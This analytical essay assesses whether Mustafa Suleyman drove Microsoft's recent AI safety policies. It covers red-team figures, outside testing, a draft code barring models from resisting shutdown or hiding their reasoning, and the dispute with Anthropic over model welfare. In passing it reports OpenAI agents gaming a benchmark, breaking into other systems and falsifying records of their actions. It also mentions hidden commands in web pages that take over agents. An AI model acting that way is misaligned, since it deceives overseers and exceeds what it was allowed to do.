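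The Office of Responsible AI also started an Emerging Technologies programme in 2025 to give teams early advice on risks that formal policies don't yet cover. Separately, Microsoft changed its whistleblower policy to include concerns about AI. Employees who think a launch is unsafe now have a clearer way to report it, but the change doesn't give them the power to stop the launch.

### The number of tests and reviews

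All three of Microsoft's main counts of tests and reviews have risen:

| Type of work | Earlier figure | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| AI Red Team operations | About 67 in 2024 (calculated) | Over 100 in 2025 |
| Sensitive Use cases | About 240 a year from 2019 to June 2025 (calculated) | Over 450 in the year to June 2026 |
| Generative AI reviews | Over 1,300 in 2024 | Nearly 2,500 in the year to June 2026 |

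The first calculated figure comes from Microsoft's statement that red teaming in 2025 was 1.5 times the previous year's level. The second is a yearly average over about six years, based on Microsoft's total of over 1,900 Sensitive Use submissions since 2019 minus the latest 450, so it doesn't show when the growth began.

These figures measure workload as well as effort. If Microsoft builds twice as many AI products, it will probably review about twice as many, even if its experts spend no more time on each. Nearly 30 per cent of the recent Sensitive Use cases, or about 135, were systems built for particular customers, so their number tends to rise with sales. More than 30 per cent involved agents or similar autonomous features, which were much rarer a few years ago.

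A higher count could also mean that more teams are following the rules. If product teams used to launch risky features without reporting them, more submissions would be an improvement. Microsoft doesn't publish how many products should have gone through review, so outsiders can't tell whether an increase comes from better compliance or more launches.

The number of red-team operations is a better measure of effort, because each one takes up specialists' time. But the AI Red Team seems to have kept up with Microsoft's launches without testing a larger share of them. There was roughly one operation for every 19 generative AI reviews in 2024. If reviews grew at a steady rate, there were about 2,000 in 2025, or one operation for every 20. This comparison is rough, since the operations could have become longer or more thorough.

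More testing also doesn't help much if the tests are poor. Researchers at Microsoft's Sociotechnical Alignment Center found serious problems with common ways of measuring red-teaming results and with using one AI model to judge another's answers. They showed that these methods can lead to unreliable conclusions about safety. Microsoft used the center's work to develop ASSERT, a free tool that turns a written description of how a system should behave into tests. Microsoft deserves credit for publishing findings that cast doubt on methods it uses itself.

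### Outside testers

In its voluntary commitments of July 2023, before Suleyman arrived, Microsoft promised to have independent experts test any new "highly capable" foundation model it trained itself, before release (Microsoft, 2023). The tests would cover dangerous capabilities, and Microsoft would share a summary of the results with key stakeholders. For OpenAI's models, it promised only to refer customers to OpenAI's own red-teaming results.

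Microsoft's promise about its own models mattered little while the company relied on OpenAI for its most capable ones. The promise became much more important once Suleyman's division started training frontier models, because his team then had to keep a commitment the company had made eight months before hiring him.

Microsoft has since entered into a memorandum of understanding with the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and a collaboration agreement with the British government's AI Security Institute. Under these agreements, evaluators with national-security expertise can examine how Microsoft's models respond to attempts to misuse them or get around their safeguards. Microsoft also works with CAISI on detecting attacks that take over an AI agent's work, and does research on evaluation with government institutes in Australia and Singapore.

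Government evaluators are particularly useful for weapons risks, because they may know things about weapons that a company's staff don't. They also have no product to sell. But the agreements don't guarantee that the evaluators will test every important model. In its 2026 report, Microsoft describes what the evaluators can do, but not which models they have tested or whether they could delay a release.

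For other risks, the company is building the External Red Team Alliance, a network that includes 18 universities on six continents. Testers who speak other languages and know other cultures may notice failures that a team in Redmond would miss, so the network will probably help more with everyday harms than with loss of control.

### How Microsoft tested MAI-Thinking-1

MAI-Thinking-1 best shows how the company's rules apply to Suleyman's models. It is a general-purpose model, so its developers had to consider more kinds of harm than they had for the division's image generators. The main risks they identified were harmful content, misuse for cyberattacks, and the dangers of a model acting as an agent.

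Microsoft AI first released the model to a select group of customers in a private preview, then opened a public preview in August 2026 after broader testing. Releasing a model in stages limits the damage from failures that earlier tests missed. It works better for common failures than for rare ones, because a small group of customers is unlikely to encounter a problem that affects one conversation in a million. It also offers little protection against a model that could help build a weapon, since one malicious user might be enough.

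According to TechRadar's *We need an AI that places humanity first*, Suleyman said the developers had also trained on "clean and commercially licensed data". Licensing partly addresses the Ethics and Society team's 2022 complaint that few artists had agreed to let anyone train a model on their work. It also protects Microsoft from lawsuits, but it does little to prevent a model from acting dangerously.

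Microsoft's 2026 report gives only a short account of this model's safety process, without a risk rating under the Frontier Governance Framework or the names of any outside testers. There may still have been a rating or outside testers, and the model card refers readers to a technical report with much more detail on the safety evaluations. The 2023 promise of outside testing covers this model only if Microsoft considers it "highly capable".

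The same report gives much more detail about the image generators MAI-Image-1 and MAI-Image-2. Developers first removed violent and abusive images from the training data. They tested MAI-Image-1 without safety filters to see what it could produce, then added filters and tried to get around them. They found that an innocent request, such as one for people on a trampoline, could produce unrequested pictures of children. So they made the filters stricter, accepting that these would sometimes block harmless pictures.

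After launching the first image model, Suleyman's division, Microsoft AI, built its own system for finding safety problems in its products. It used the system alongside the company's central tests when launching the second model. This added to Microsoft's safety testing, though the published example concerns everyday harms from images.

### The draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct

Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* (2026), published in draft on 14 September, sets rules for how the division's models should behave. It doesn't apply to the models that Microsoft buys from OpenAI and Anthropic. Revell (2026) reported in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* that the 37-page draft would guide the development of models in 2027 and beyond. Microsoft AI had therefore not yet used it in training, so the draft can't be the reason MAI-Thinking-1 behaves as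 it does.

Microsoft AI asked for public comments in *Humanist AI in practice* (2026). It doesn't appear to have published a revised version by early December 2026. The consultation covers limits on both training and deployment, according to *Microsoft AI opens review on Humanist AI Code of Conduct* (Daws, 2026).

Herrera reported that the code sets out a chain of command, which ranks the people and organisations that give a model instructions to establish whose instructions it should follow when they disagree. For example, a bank might tell a customer-service model not to reveal account details, and a customer might tell it to ignore the bank. Without a ranking, the model could follow whichever instruction was more recent or more persuasive. A ranking also helps when an agent reads a web page containing hidden commands, because the page's author has no authority over the agent.

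Someone high in the chain could give a harmful order, so the code doesn't rely on obedience alone. It also bans certain actions, according to Woollacott (2026), in *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development*. Bishop (2026), in *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown*, named two of them: models must not resist being shut down or hide their reasoning.

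The two rules support each other, because people need to see a model's reasoning to notice that something is wrong, and they need to be able to shut the model down to stop or correct it. The rule on reasoning also fits with Suleyman's earlier promise to give up some capability so that people can understand how his models think. That rule will be harder to check than the shutdown rule, because developers can test whether a model accepts a shutdown command, but a model's written reasoning may leave out what led to its answer.

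The code is mainly a method of alignment, because it works only if training makes a model follow it. This is a little surprising, since Suleyman had argued in January that the industry should work on containment first. A model that has learned not to resist shutdown might still resist in a situation its training didn't cover. Containment would mean a shutdown switch the model can't reach, whatever it has learned. Microsoft's company-wide security rules, which include access controls and shutdown mechanisms, are closer to containment than the parts of Suleyman's code described here.

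The draft also covers claims of consciousness, which Suleyman had been writing about for a year. In *Seemingly Conscious AI is Coming*, he warned that developers could build an AI that convincingly imitates consciousness, using existing technology and some that would mature within two or three years. In a passage that Willison (2025) quoted in August, Suleyman proposed that AI should not claim to have feelings or experiences, or suggest that it suffers or wants to live independently. He thinks such claims exploit people's empathy.

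TechSpot's *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings* (2026) cites a 2024 University of Waterloo survey in which 67 per cent of 300 Americans attributed some degree of consciousness to ChatGPT. More frequent users were more likely to do so.

### The dispute with Anthropic over model welfare

Claude's constitution, which Anthropic published in January 2026 and uses in training, has a similar purpose but a different view of consciousness. In it, Anthropic says it isn't sure whether Claude is a moral patient, meaning a being whose interests matter morally, but considers the possibility serious enough to justify caution. Anthropic calls its work on this question "model welfare".

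Suleyman's criticism grew over the year. In June, he called Anthropic's approach "really, really dangerous", according to eWeek's *Microsoft AI Chief Calls Claude Consciousness Speculation ‘Dangerous’* (2026). In September, two days after his division published its own code, he made three main objections in *A warning about ‘model welfare’* (2026).

First, he thinks Anthropic's reasoning is circular. The company trains Claude on a text that says Claude's moral status is uncertain, Claude then expresses the same uncertainty, and people may take this as a sign of an inner life. Second, he says Anthropic trains Claude to imitate human traits, such as preferences and curiosity about its own existence. Third, he argues that consciousness is probably biological because it evolved to help living things survive, while AI has no body to keep alive.

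Suleyman's main worry is control, because a system that has learned it may deserve rights could act as though people were violating them. He also objects to Anthropic telling Claude to feel free to be a "conscientious objector" and refuse to help the company. Constantin reported that Suleyman considers the term historically and legally "loaded".

Anthropic bases its case for caution on expert opinion as well as what Claude says about itself. Its *Exploring model welfare* cites a report by experts, including the philosopher David Chalmers, who thought that AI systems might become conscious in the near future and might then deserve moral consideration. The company presents model welfare as part of developing AI safely and responsibly. If a model can suffer, treating it as an object could cause harm on a vast scale, while some precautions require little effort. In October, for example, Anthropic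 banned "sustained and needless" cruelty to its models, a rule that affects only extreme cases.

Suleyman is right that Claude's statements about its own consciousness are weak evidence, because training shapes them. But when a model has learned to say it isn't conscious, its denials are weak evidence for the same reason. If Microsoft trains its models to avoid claiming consciousness, the absence of such claims won't show that the models have no experiences. The answer has to come from other evidence. Suleyman accepts that the science of consciousness "is not settled", so his flat statement that AIs are not conscious goes further than his argument supports.

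His point about control is more persuasive, but his main example doesn't fit it well. He describes how about 1,200 OpenAI agents, trying to get the highest score on a benchmark, exchanged more than 70,000 messages, broke into other systems and falsified records of their actions. He asks readers to imagine that the agents had also believed they had rights. That belief might have made them behave worse, but they did all this in pursuit of an ordinary goal, without being taught that they were conscious, so the incident is a better argument for containment than against model welfare.

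The two companies' rules are also more alike than the argument suggests. Claude's constitution gives first priority to not undermining legitimate human oversight, including a decision by Anthropic to shut the model down. Refusing a task is different from resisting shutdown, and Microsoft's models also need to refuse some requests. The disagreement is mostly about whether telling a model that it might have interests makes it less likely to accept human control. Researchers could test this by training similar models with and without text that says so, then comparing how they respond to correction.

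Suleyman has a mixed commercial interest in the dispute. Microsoft invests in Anthropic, but he said in June that he wanted to "eliminate" what Microsoft pays for Anthropic's models. His views on consciousness predate that remark, so competition is unlikely to be the main reason for them.

A podcast host asked Suleyman whether Microsoft would ever protect its models' feelings the way Anthropic does. He replied, "No. Not while I'm around," TechSpot reported on 1 December. The answer suggests that he has authority over how Microsoft AI trains its models, though it was never clear that he had such authority over the company's other safety rules.

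### Disclosing capabilities to third parties

When Suleyman released the draft code, he also told Herrera that the leading laboratories should coordinate on safety by "disclosing how capable your models are to responsible third parties". This could warn governments of a dangerous ability before it spread. It could also make a slowdown easier to agree on, because each company would have less reason to fear that a rival was secretly far ahead.

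His proposal is less demanding than one Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made two days earlier. Amodei promised to give independent evaluators permanent, employee-like access to Anthropic so that they could check its safety practices and report incidents. Outsiders who know only how capable a model is can't tell whether its developer is handling it carefully. Suleyman said that laboratories had discussed embedded evaluators for years but still had to settle, among other things, when the evaluators would start and how they would work with regulators.

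He declined to say whether Microsoft would join a safety agreement that other laboratories were discussing. His call added little to Microsoft's existing commitments, since the company had promised outside testing in 2023 and had since signed agreements with the American and British institutes. It would matter more if he persuaded other companies to make similar commitments, or if Microsoft published the outside testers' findings.

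### Who originated each change

Company-wide policies usually start in the Office of Responsible AI. Microsoft said in its 2025 report that the office decides which new policies are needed based on factors such as new laws, red-team findings and product plans. The office then leads the drafting and consults researchers, engineers, lawyers and other policy experts. Suleyman's staff could have influenced a policy at that stage without Microsoft mentioning them.

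| Change | Originator, as far as documents show | Suleyman's documented role |
|---|---|---|
| Promise of outside testing for Microsoft's own models, July 2023 | Microsoft, in its voluntary commitments | None, as he had not joined |
| Frontier Governance Framework, February 2025 | Microsoft, following the commitments it made with fifteen other organisations | None |
| Framework update, early 2026 | Microsoft, in response to regulation and feedback | None |
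| Rewritten Responsible AI Standard, 2026 | More than 80 employees from over 30 teams | None |
| More red-team operations, 2025 | AI Red Team; no named executive | None |
| Agreements with CAISI and the UK institute | Microsoft as a company | None |
| Microsoft AI's safety-testing system | Microsoft AI | Head of the division |
| Draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, September 2026 | Microsoft AI | Unveiled and promoted it |
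| Refusal to adopt model-welfare measures | Suleyman | Stated it as his own position |

The Sensitive Interactions Policy is harder to attribute. Its ban on chatbots that act like people closely resembles what Suleyman proposed in an August 2025 essay, and Microsoft introduced the policy within about a year. He also ran the consumer version of Copilot until March 2026, so the policy applied directly to one of his main products. However, Microsoft doesn't credit him or cite his essay. It justifies the policy by citing people's use of chatbots for emotional support and the risks to children and other vulnerable users. The office probably consulted his division, and he may well have argued for the policy, but there is no public evidence that he originated it.

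## What else could explain the changes since 2024?

Microsoft has more safety rules and reviews more AI products than it did when it hired Suleyman in March 2024, but that doesn't show that he caused the increases. Nobody can observe what Microsoft would have spent on safety if it had hired someone else to run Microsoft AI, so the best available way to judge his effect is to compare rival explanations with the record.

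Microsoft in 2023 is a poor guide to what the company would have been in 2026 without Suleyman, because in those years a European AI law took effect, AI agents became common, and Microsoft won the right to build frontier models. A before-and-after comparison would mix the effects of all three with his. It could also miss an effect he did have, since safety spending would look flat if he had prevented cuts that competition would otherwise have caused.

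How influential Suleyman seems also depends on whom he is compared with. He would look influential beside a product executive with no interest in safety, but much less so beside another founder with similar fears. The fairest comparison is with the person Microsoft would otherwise have hired, but outsiders don't know who that was.

### Three explanations

Suleyman's beliefs may have changed Microsoft's priorities, or only its language. Or the changes may have come from law, earlier promises, customers and the company's move into frontier models. Each should have left different traces:

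| Explanation | When changes should appear | Where they should appear | Type of safety work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suleyman's beliefs changed priorities | After March 2024, as he gained staff and computing power | Mostly in Microsoft AI | Keeping advanced AI under control; limits on AI that seems conscious |
| His beliefs changed the language but not the resources | Around launches, interviews and public controversies | Essays, speeches and codes | Principles and pledges that cost little |
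| Law, promises, customers and frontier models drove the change | Around legal deadlines and new products, with some changes before he arrived | Central offices and every product division | Tests, reviews and documents that outsiders ask for |

More than one can be true, since a law might explain why Microsoft tests a model while Suleyman's beliefs explain what it tests for.

### Did his beliefs change priorities?

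Suleyman is in a position to make a difference. He spent years trying to give outsiders some authority over DeepMind, and at Microsoft he reports directly to Nadella. The head of a division makes many decisions that no company rule covers, such as how many engineers work on safety and whether a model needs another month of testing. Few of these decisions would appear in a transparency report, so the public record could understate his influence.

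Some of the changes are the kind Suleyman would be expected to make, and they happened in the division he runs. Microsoft AI has a group that studies frontier risks, its own system for finding safety problems, and a draft code that forbids its models from resisting shutdown. The division's position on consciousness most clearly reflects his own beliefs. A law or a customer might demand a chatbot that doesn't pose as a person, but the division also refuses to protect models' feelings, a position he has personally argued for.

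The timing fits less well. Microsoft AI was advertising for engineers to do safety post-training by December 2025, 21 months after Suleyman arrived, and published its draft code nine months after that. The delay is partly defensible because he arguably had no frontier models to make safe until the contract with OpenAI changed in October 2025, but he had been in charge of Copilot from the start.

The jobs also fit the other explanations. Anyone setting up a laboratory to build frontier models would need engineers to train them to refuse dangerous requests. Suleyman is also not the only person making decisions there. By August 2026, Ali Farhadi was leading the superintelligence team, according to *Microsoft 2.5* (Foley, 2026). Farhadi described the team's long-term mission as self-sufficiency, which is a commercial goal.

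### Did they change only the language?

Microsoft can talk about safety without spending much on it, and such talk is useful to a company that came late to frontier models. It can attract researchers who worry about the technology and reassure businesses that might buy it. Goldman and Kahn described the phrase "humanist superintelligence" as a deliberate contrast with the goals of rivals such as OpenAI and Meta. Under this explanation, Suleyman could still believe what he says about safety but fail to get the budget he wanted.

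Suleyman released the draft code on a Monday, when AI safety was in the news. Herrera reported that an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, had just resigned and warned that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. On the Friday before the release, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, hinted at a safety collaboration among laboratories, and the next day Dario Amodei of Anthropic set out a plan to slow AI development. These events could explain why Suleyman chose that Monday, but they can't explain much of the code's content, because a company is unlikely to write 37 pages of rules for its models in less than a week.

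When Suleyman said in late November that companies shouldn't build AI they can't align, The News International reported that he was joining other leading figures in AI who wanted stricter safety measures, as concern grew about unreleased models thought too dangerous to deploy. When the heads of several laboratories change their tone at about the same time, a shared cause is a more likely explanation than one man's beliefs.

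Microsoft was also talking about human control before it hired Suleyman. In July 2023, Microsoft (2023) voluntarily committed to safety practices that would keep its high-risk models and applications "within human control". Where a highly capable model ran critical infrastructure, such as a power grid, the company would add "safety brakes" to disengage the system if it behaved in unintended ways. Suleyman has since made this language more prominent and applied it to superintelligence.

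It is harder to check whether resources stayed the same, because Microsoft has published no headcount since the one for the end of 2023. The frontier-risk group is evidence that they did not stay exactly the same, because its researchers cost money. The code is unlikely to have cost much yet, because Microsoft AI will apply it only from 2027.

Public statements about safety can also lead to more resources for it later. An employee can quote a published rule to a manager who wants to skip a test, and a journalist can ask why a model broke it. This makes a public promise harder for a company to ignore, even if its executives made it mainly for effect.

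### Did law, promises, customers and frontier models drive the change?

Microsoft had committed itself to much of its later safety work before Suleyman arrived. In July 2023 it promised an annual transparency report, outside testing of its most capable models, and, before training each such model, a plan setting out safeguards for the whole training process. These promises would have applied to any head of Microsoft AI who started training highly capable models. Within two months of Suleyman's arrival, Microsoft reported that it was building up its capacity for outside testing to keep its White House commitments.

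The European Union's AI Act explains another group of changes. Its first obligations took effect on 2 February 2025 and included a ban on social scoring, in which an organisation rates people by their behaviour or character and treats them worse as a result. According to its 2025 report, Microsoft prepared by sending engineering teams questions about products already on the market, and experts followed up where an answer suggested a forbidden use. The company also restricted more uses internally and changed its contracts to bar customers from using its services for social scoring.

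Obligations for general-purpose models were due to follow in August 2025. Microsoft wrote new requirements for evaluating and documenting these models, and began connecting its compliance system to the infrastructure used to train them so that it could record training details automatically. This work took staff time. It happened close to legal deadlines, under central direction and across many product teams, as one would expect if the law were the cause.

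Customers gave Microsoft a commercial reason to do more. The same report cites a survey by the research firm IDC in which over 30 per cent of respondents said that a lack of tools for governing AI and managing its risks was the main barrier to adopting it. Microsoft sells such tools, so it has an interest in publicising the result, but also in showing that it manages its own risks. By September 2026, Microsoft had certified products including Microsoft 365 Copilot and GitHub Copilot, its programming assistant, against ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI. Businesses can check for this certification before they buy.

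The technology changed too. In its 2026 report, Microsoft listed five trends that had affected its responsible AI programme over the previous year: faster but uneven adoption of AI, more capable agents, growing misuse, people turning to chatbots for support, and new regulation. Microsoft didn't include a change of leadership, but this is weak evidence against Suleyman's influence because few companies would credit one executive in such a report.

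Microsoft's statements about agents are better evidence. An agent can connect several models and tools and take a long series of actions, so testing one model alone may miss how the whole system fails. Microsoft responded with verifiable identities for agents, rules about which tools each may use, and ways for an administrator to block one. It also cited agents as its reason for adding loss of control to its *Frontier Governance Framework*. Loss of control is one of Suleyman's main concerns, but this work was part of the company-wide programme and had a technical cause that would have existed without him.

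This explanation also has gaps. A law sets a minimum, so it can't explain why a company does more. Pressure from the American government was also weak by September 2026, when President Trump dismissed predictions of an AI catastrophe as exaggerated, according to Herrera. Washington is therefore an unlikely source of the draft code.

The move into frontier models is also not fully separate from Suleyman. He told Goldman and Kahn in November 2025 that Microsoft AI had been working towards self-sufficiency for about a year. If he helped persuade Microsoft to build frontier models, he deserves some credit for the safety work they require and shares responsibility for the new risks.

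### Comparing Microsoft with other companies

One way to separate Suleyman's effect from changes that affected the whole industry is to subtract the change at similar companies that didn't hire him. Economists call this method difference-in-differences:

Effect = (Microsoft after − Microsoft before) − (comparison firms after − comparison firms before)

The numbers in this example are invented. They show the percentage of each company's AI staff who work on safety:

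| Invented example | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 4% | 6% | +2 points |
| Comparison firms | 5% | 6.5% | +1.5 points |
| Difference between the changes | | | +0.5 points |

Suleyman's estimated effect is only half a percentage point, because Microsoft's share rose by two points and the other companies' rose by one and a half without him. A before-and-after comparison of Microsoft alone would give an estimate of two points. If the other companies had risen from 5 to 8 per cent, the estimate would be minus one point, and Microsoft would have fallen behind even though its own share had grown by half.

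The method works only if Microsoft would have changed in the same way as the comparison firms without Suleyman. Economists usually check whether the companies were changing in parallel before the event, which requires several earlier figures for each. Microsoft would probably fail this test against OpenAI or Anthropic, because it started building frontier models much later and had more safety work to catch up on. A company that started at about the same time as Microsoft would be a better match.

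The formula can also overstate the effect when staff move between the companies being compared. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that Microsoft and a rival each have 1,000 AI staff, of whom 50 work on safety, and that ten of the rival's safety staff move to Microsoft. Microsoft's share rises from 5 to about 5.9 per cent and the rival's falls to about 4. The formula gives an effect of 1.9 points, twice the real increase at Microsoft, although the two companies together employ no more safety staff than before. This could matter because Microsoft hired several of the superintelligence team's researchers from other leading laboratories.

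Because only Microsoft hired Suleyman, it would also be hard to tell his effect from chance. A researcher could repeat the calculation for each rival as if it had hired him. If rivals often showed gaps of half a point, a gap of that size at Microsoft would be weak evidence that he had an effect.

Microsoft's publications allow a rough estimate of only one of the four inputs, the company's own "before" figure, based on its 2023 headcounts. Its "after" figure is missing, so the calculation would be incomplete even with full data from every rival. The rivals' data would also have to cover the same kinds of staff, and a count of alignment researchers at one laboratory isn't comparable with Microsoft's much broader total.

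The method is of some use for promises, because their dates are public. Microsoft made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in May 2024 together with fifteen other organisations, so comparing it with them shows no difference in the promises made. Suleyman could still have affected how strictly Microsoft keeps those promises.

### Microsoft chose Suleyman

Even a clear difference from other companies might not be Suleyman's doing, because Microsoft didn't pick him at random. If it already planned to take safety more seriously, it might have looked for a leader who agreed. The new priority would then have led to his hiring, and the later changes might have happened under anyone the company chose.

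Microsoft and Suleyman agreed on a good deal before 2024. In its July 2023 commitments, Microsoft supported licences for developing and deploying highly capable models, and Suleyman also called for such licences that year. His company, Inflection, made its own commitments at the White House in July. Microsoft says its "human-centered" approach to AI began under Nadella in 2016.

Nadella still talks in similar terms. The day before Suleyman released the code, Compton (2026) reported in *Microsoft CEO says superintelligence must remain 'under human control'* that Nadella thinks any pursuit of superintelligence must help humanity. Nadella also wanted wider access to AI and more control for businesses over the models they use, which would suit Microsoft because it sells AI to businesses. Suleyman may have persuaded Nadella about human control, but Microsoft's 2023 promises make it more likely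 that they already agreed.

In the 2024 memo announcing Suleyman's appointment, Nadella gave him no specific safety duty, which somewhat weakens this argument. If safety played no part in the choice, Microsoft got Suleyman's views on it more or less by accident, and the company is less likely to have planned any later increase in safety work. The selection problem remains, though, because a memo to employees may not include all of Nadella's reasons.

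### Do executives change company policy?

Economists have studied the same problem with much larger samples. Bertrand and Schoar (2003), in *Managing with Style*, followed slightly more than 500 top managers who had each worked for at least two large American companies, for three years or more at each, between 1969 and 1999. They wanted to know whether a manager's habits, such as taking on debt or spending heavily on research, followed the manager from one company to the next. Their statistical model was:

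yᵢₜ = αₜ + γᵢ + βXᵢₜ + λ + εᵢₜ

Here y is a policy, such as research spending, at company *i* in year *t*. The model accounts for the year (α), lasting differences between companies (γ) and changes in a company's circumstances (βX). The term λ represents the effects of individual managers, and ε is what remains unexplained.

Adding the managers improved the model for most policies. For research and development, the model explained 78 per cent of the variation without managers, 79 per cent with chief executives included, and 83 per cent with finance chiefs and other top managers as well. The other top managers are the most relevant to Suleyman, because 44 per cent of them ran divisions. When a manager's first company spent one percentage point more on research than the model predicted, the manager's second company tended to spend about 0.65 points more than predicted.

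Bertrand and Schoar then checked whether the changes had begun before the manager arrived. They pretended that each manager had joined the second company three years early and looked only at the years before the real arrival. The figure for research fell from 0.65 to 0.09, so most of the change happened after the manager arrived. Microsoft's draft code would pass such a test, but some of its other changes would fail because they began before Suleyman arrived, including the growth in responsible AI staff during 2023 and the promise of outside testing.

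A board may decide on a change and wait for the new manager before making it, so passing the test doesn't prove that the manager caused the change. Bertrand and Schoar acknowledged this and wrote that they weren't trying to estimate a causal effect, since companies don't choose their executives at random.

Fee, Hadlock and Pierce (2013), in *Managers with and without Style*, came closer to studying random changes of leader by looking at chief executives who left for reasons unrelated to the company's plans. In an earlier version, which Small (2011) posted as *Managers Who Lack Style*, they used deaths, health problems and some ordinary retirements in a sample of 8,615 companies. If leaders have strong personal styles, replacing one unexpectedly should change a company's policies more than usual, in one direction or another. They found no significant sign of this in companies' growth, investment,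 debt or profits.

When a leader left because of the company's own circumstances or decisions, however, Fee and colleagues found unusually large policy changes, especially where the company probably had more candidates to choose from. They concluded that leaders may well affect policy, but in ways the board expects when it hires them. They also found no evidence that managers carry a style from one employer to another, and thought the usual statistical tests were unsuitable for detecting one.

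Jarosiewicz and Ross (2023) added to those doubts in *Revisiting managerial “style”*. They repeated Bertrand and Schoar's analysis and mostly got weaker results. When they randomly assigned managers to companies where those managers had never worked, the estimated effects were generally as strong as in the real data. Much of managers' apparent influence could therefore come from the statistical method.

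Leaders may still make a difference. In *Good and Bad CEOs*, Jenter, Matveyev and Roth (2026) studied 449 deaths of chief executives at listed American companies, focusing on the 152 sudden ones. The average effect on share prices was small, but the price fell by at least 13 per cent after a tenth of the sudden deaths and rose by at least 11 per cent after another tenth. Profitability also barely changed on average, because gains at some companies cancelled out losses at others. Jenter and colleagues point out that Fee and colleagues combined sudden deaths with deaths that followed an illness, which may give a company time to prepare.

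An average from this research therefore can't show whether one particular executive mattered. The research also covers profits, debt and investment, not AI safety. Most of it concerns people who ran whole companies, while Suleyman runs one division of a very large one. Jenter and colleagues found that share prices fell after sudden deaths at small companies but not at large ones, possibly because one person has more control over a small company.

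Microsoft chose to hire Suleyman, so his case most resembles the planned leadership changes that Fee and colleagues studied. After those changes, companies did change course, in directions their boards expected. In 2024 Nadella wanted better consumer products quickly, and by 2026 he wanted Microsoft to have its own advanced models. If the pattern holds, Suleyman is more likely to have changed how fast Microsoft builds AI than the share of its resources that goes to safety.
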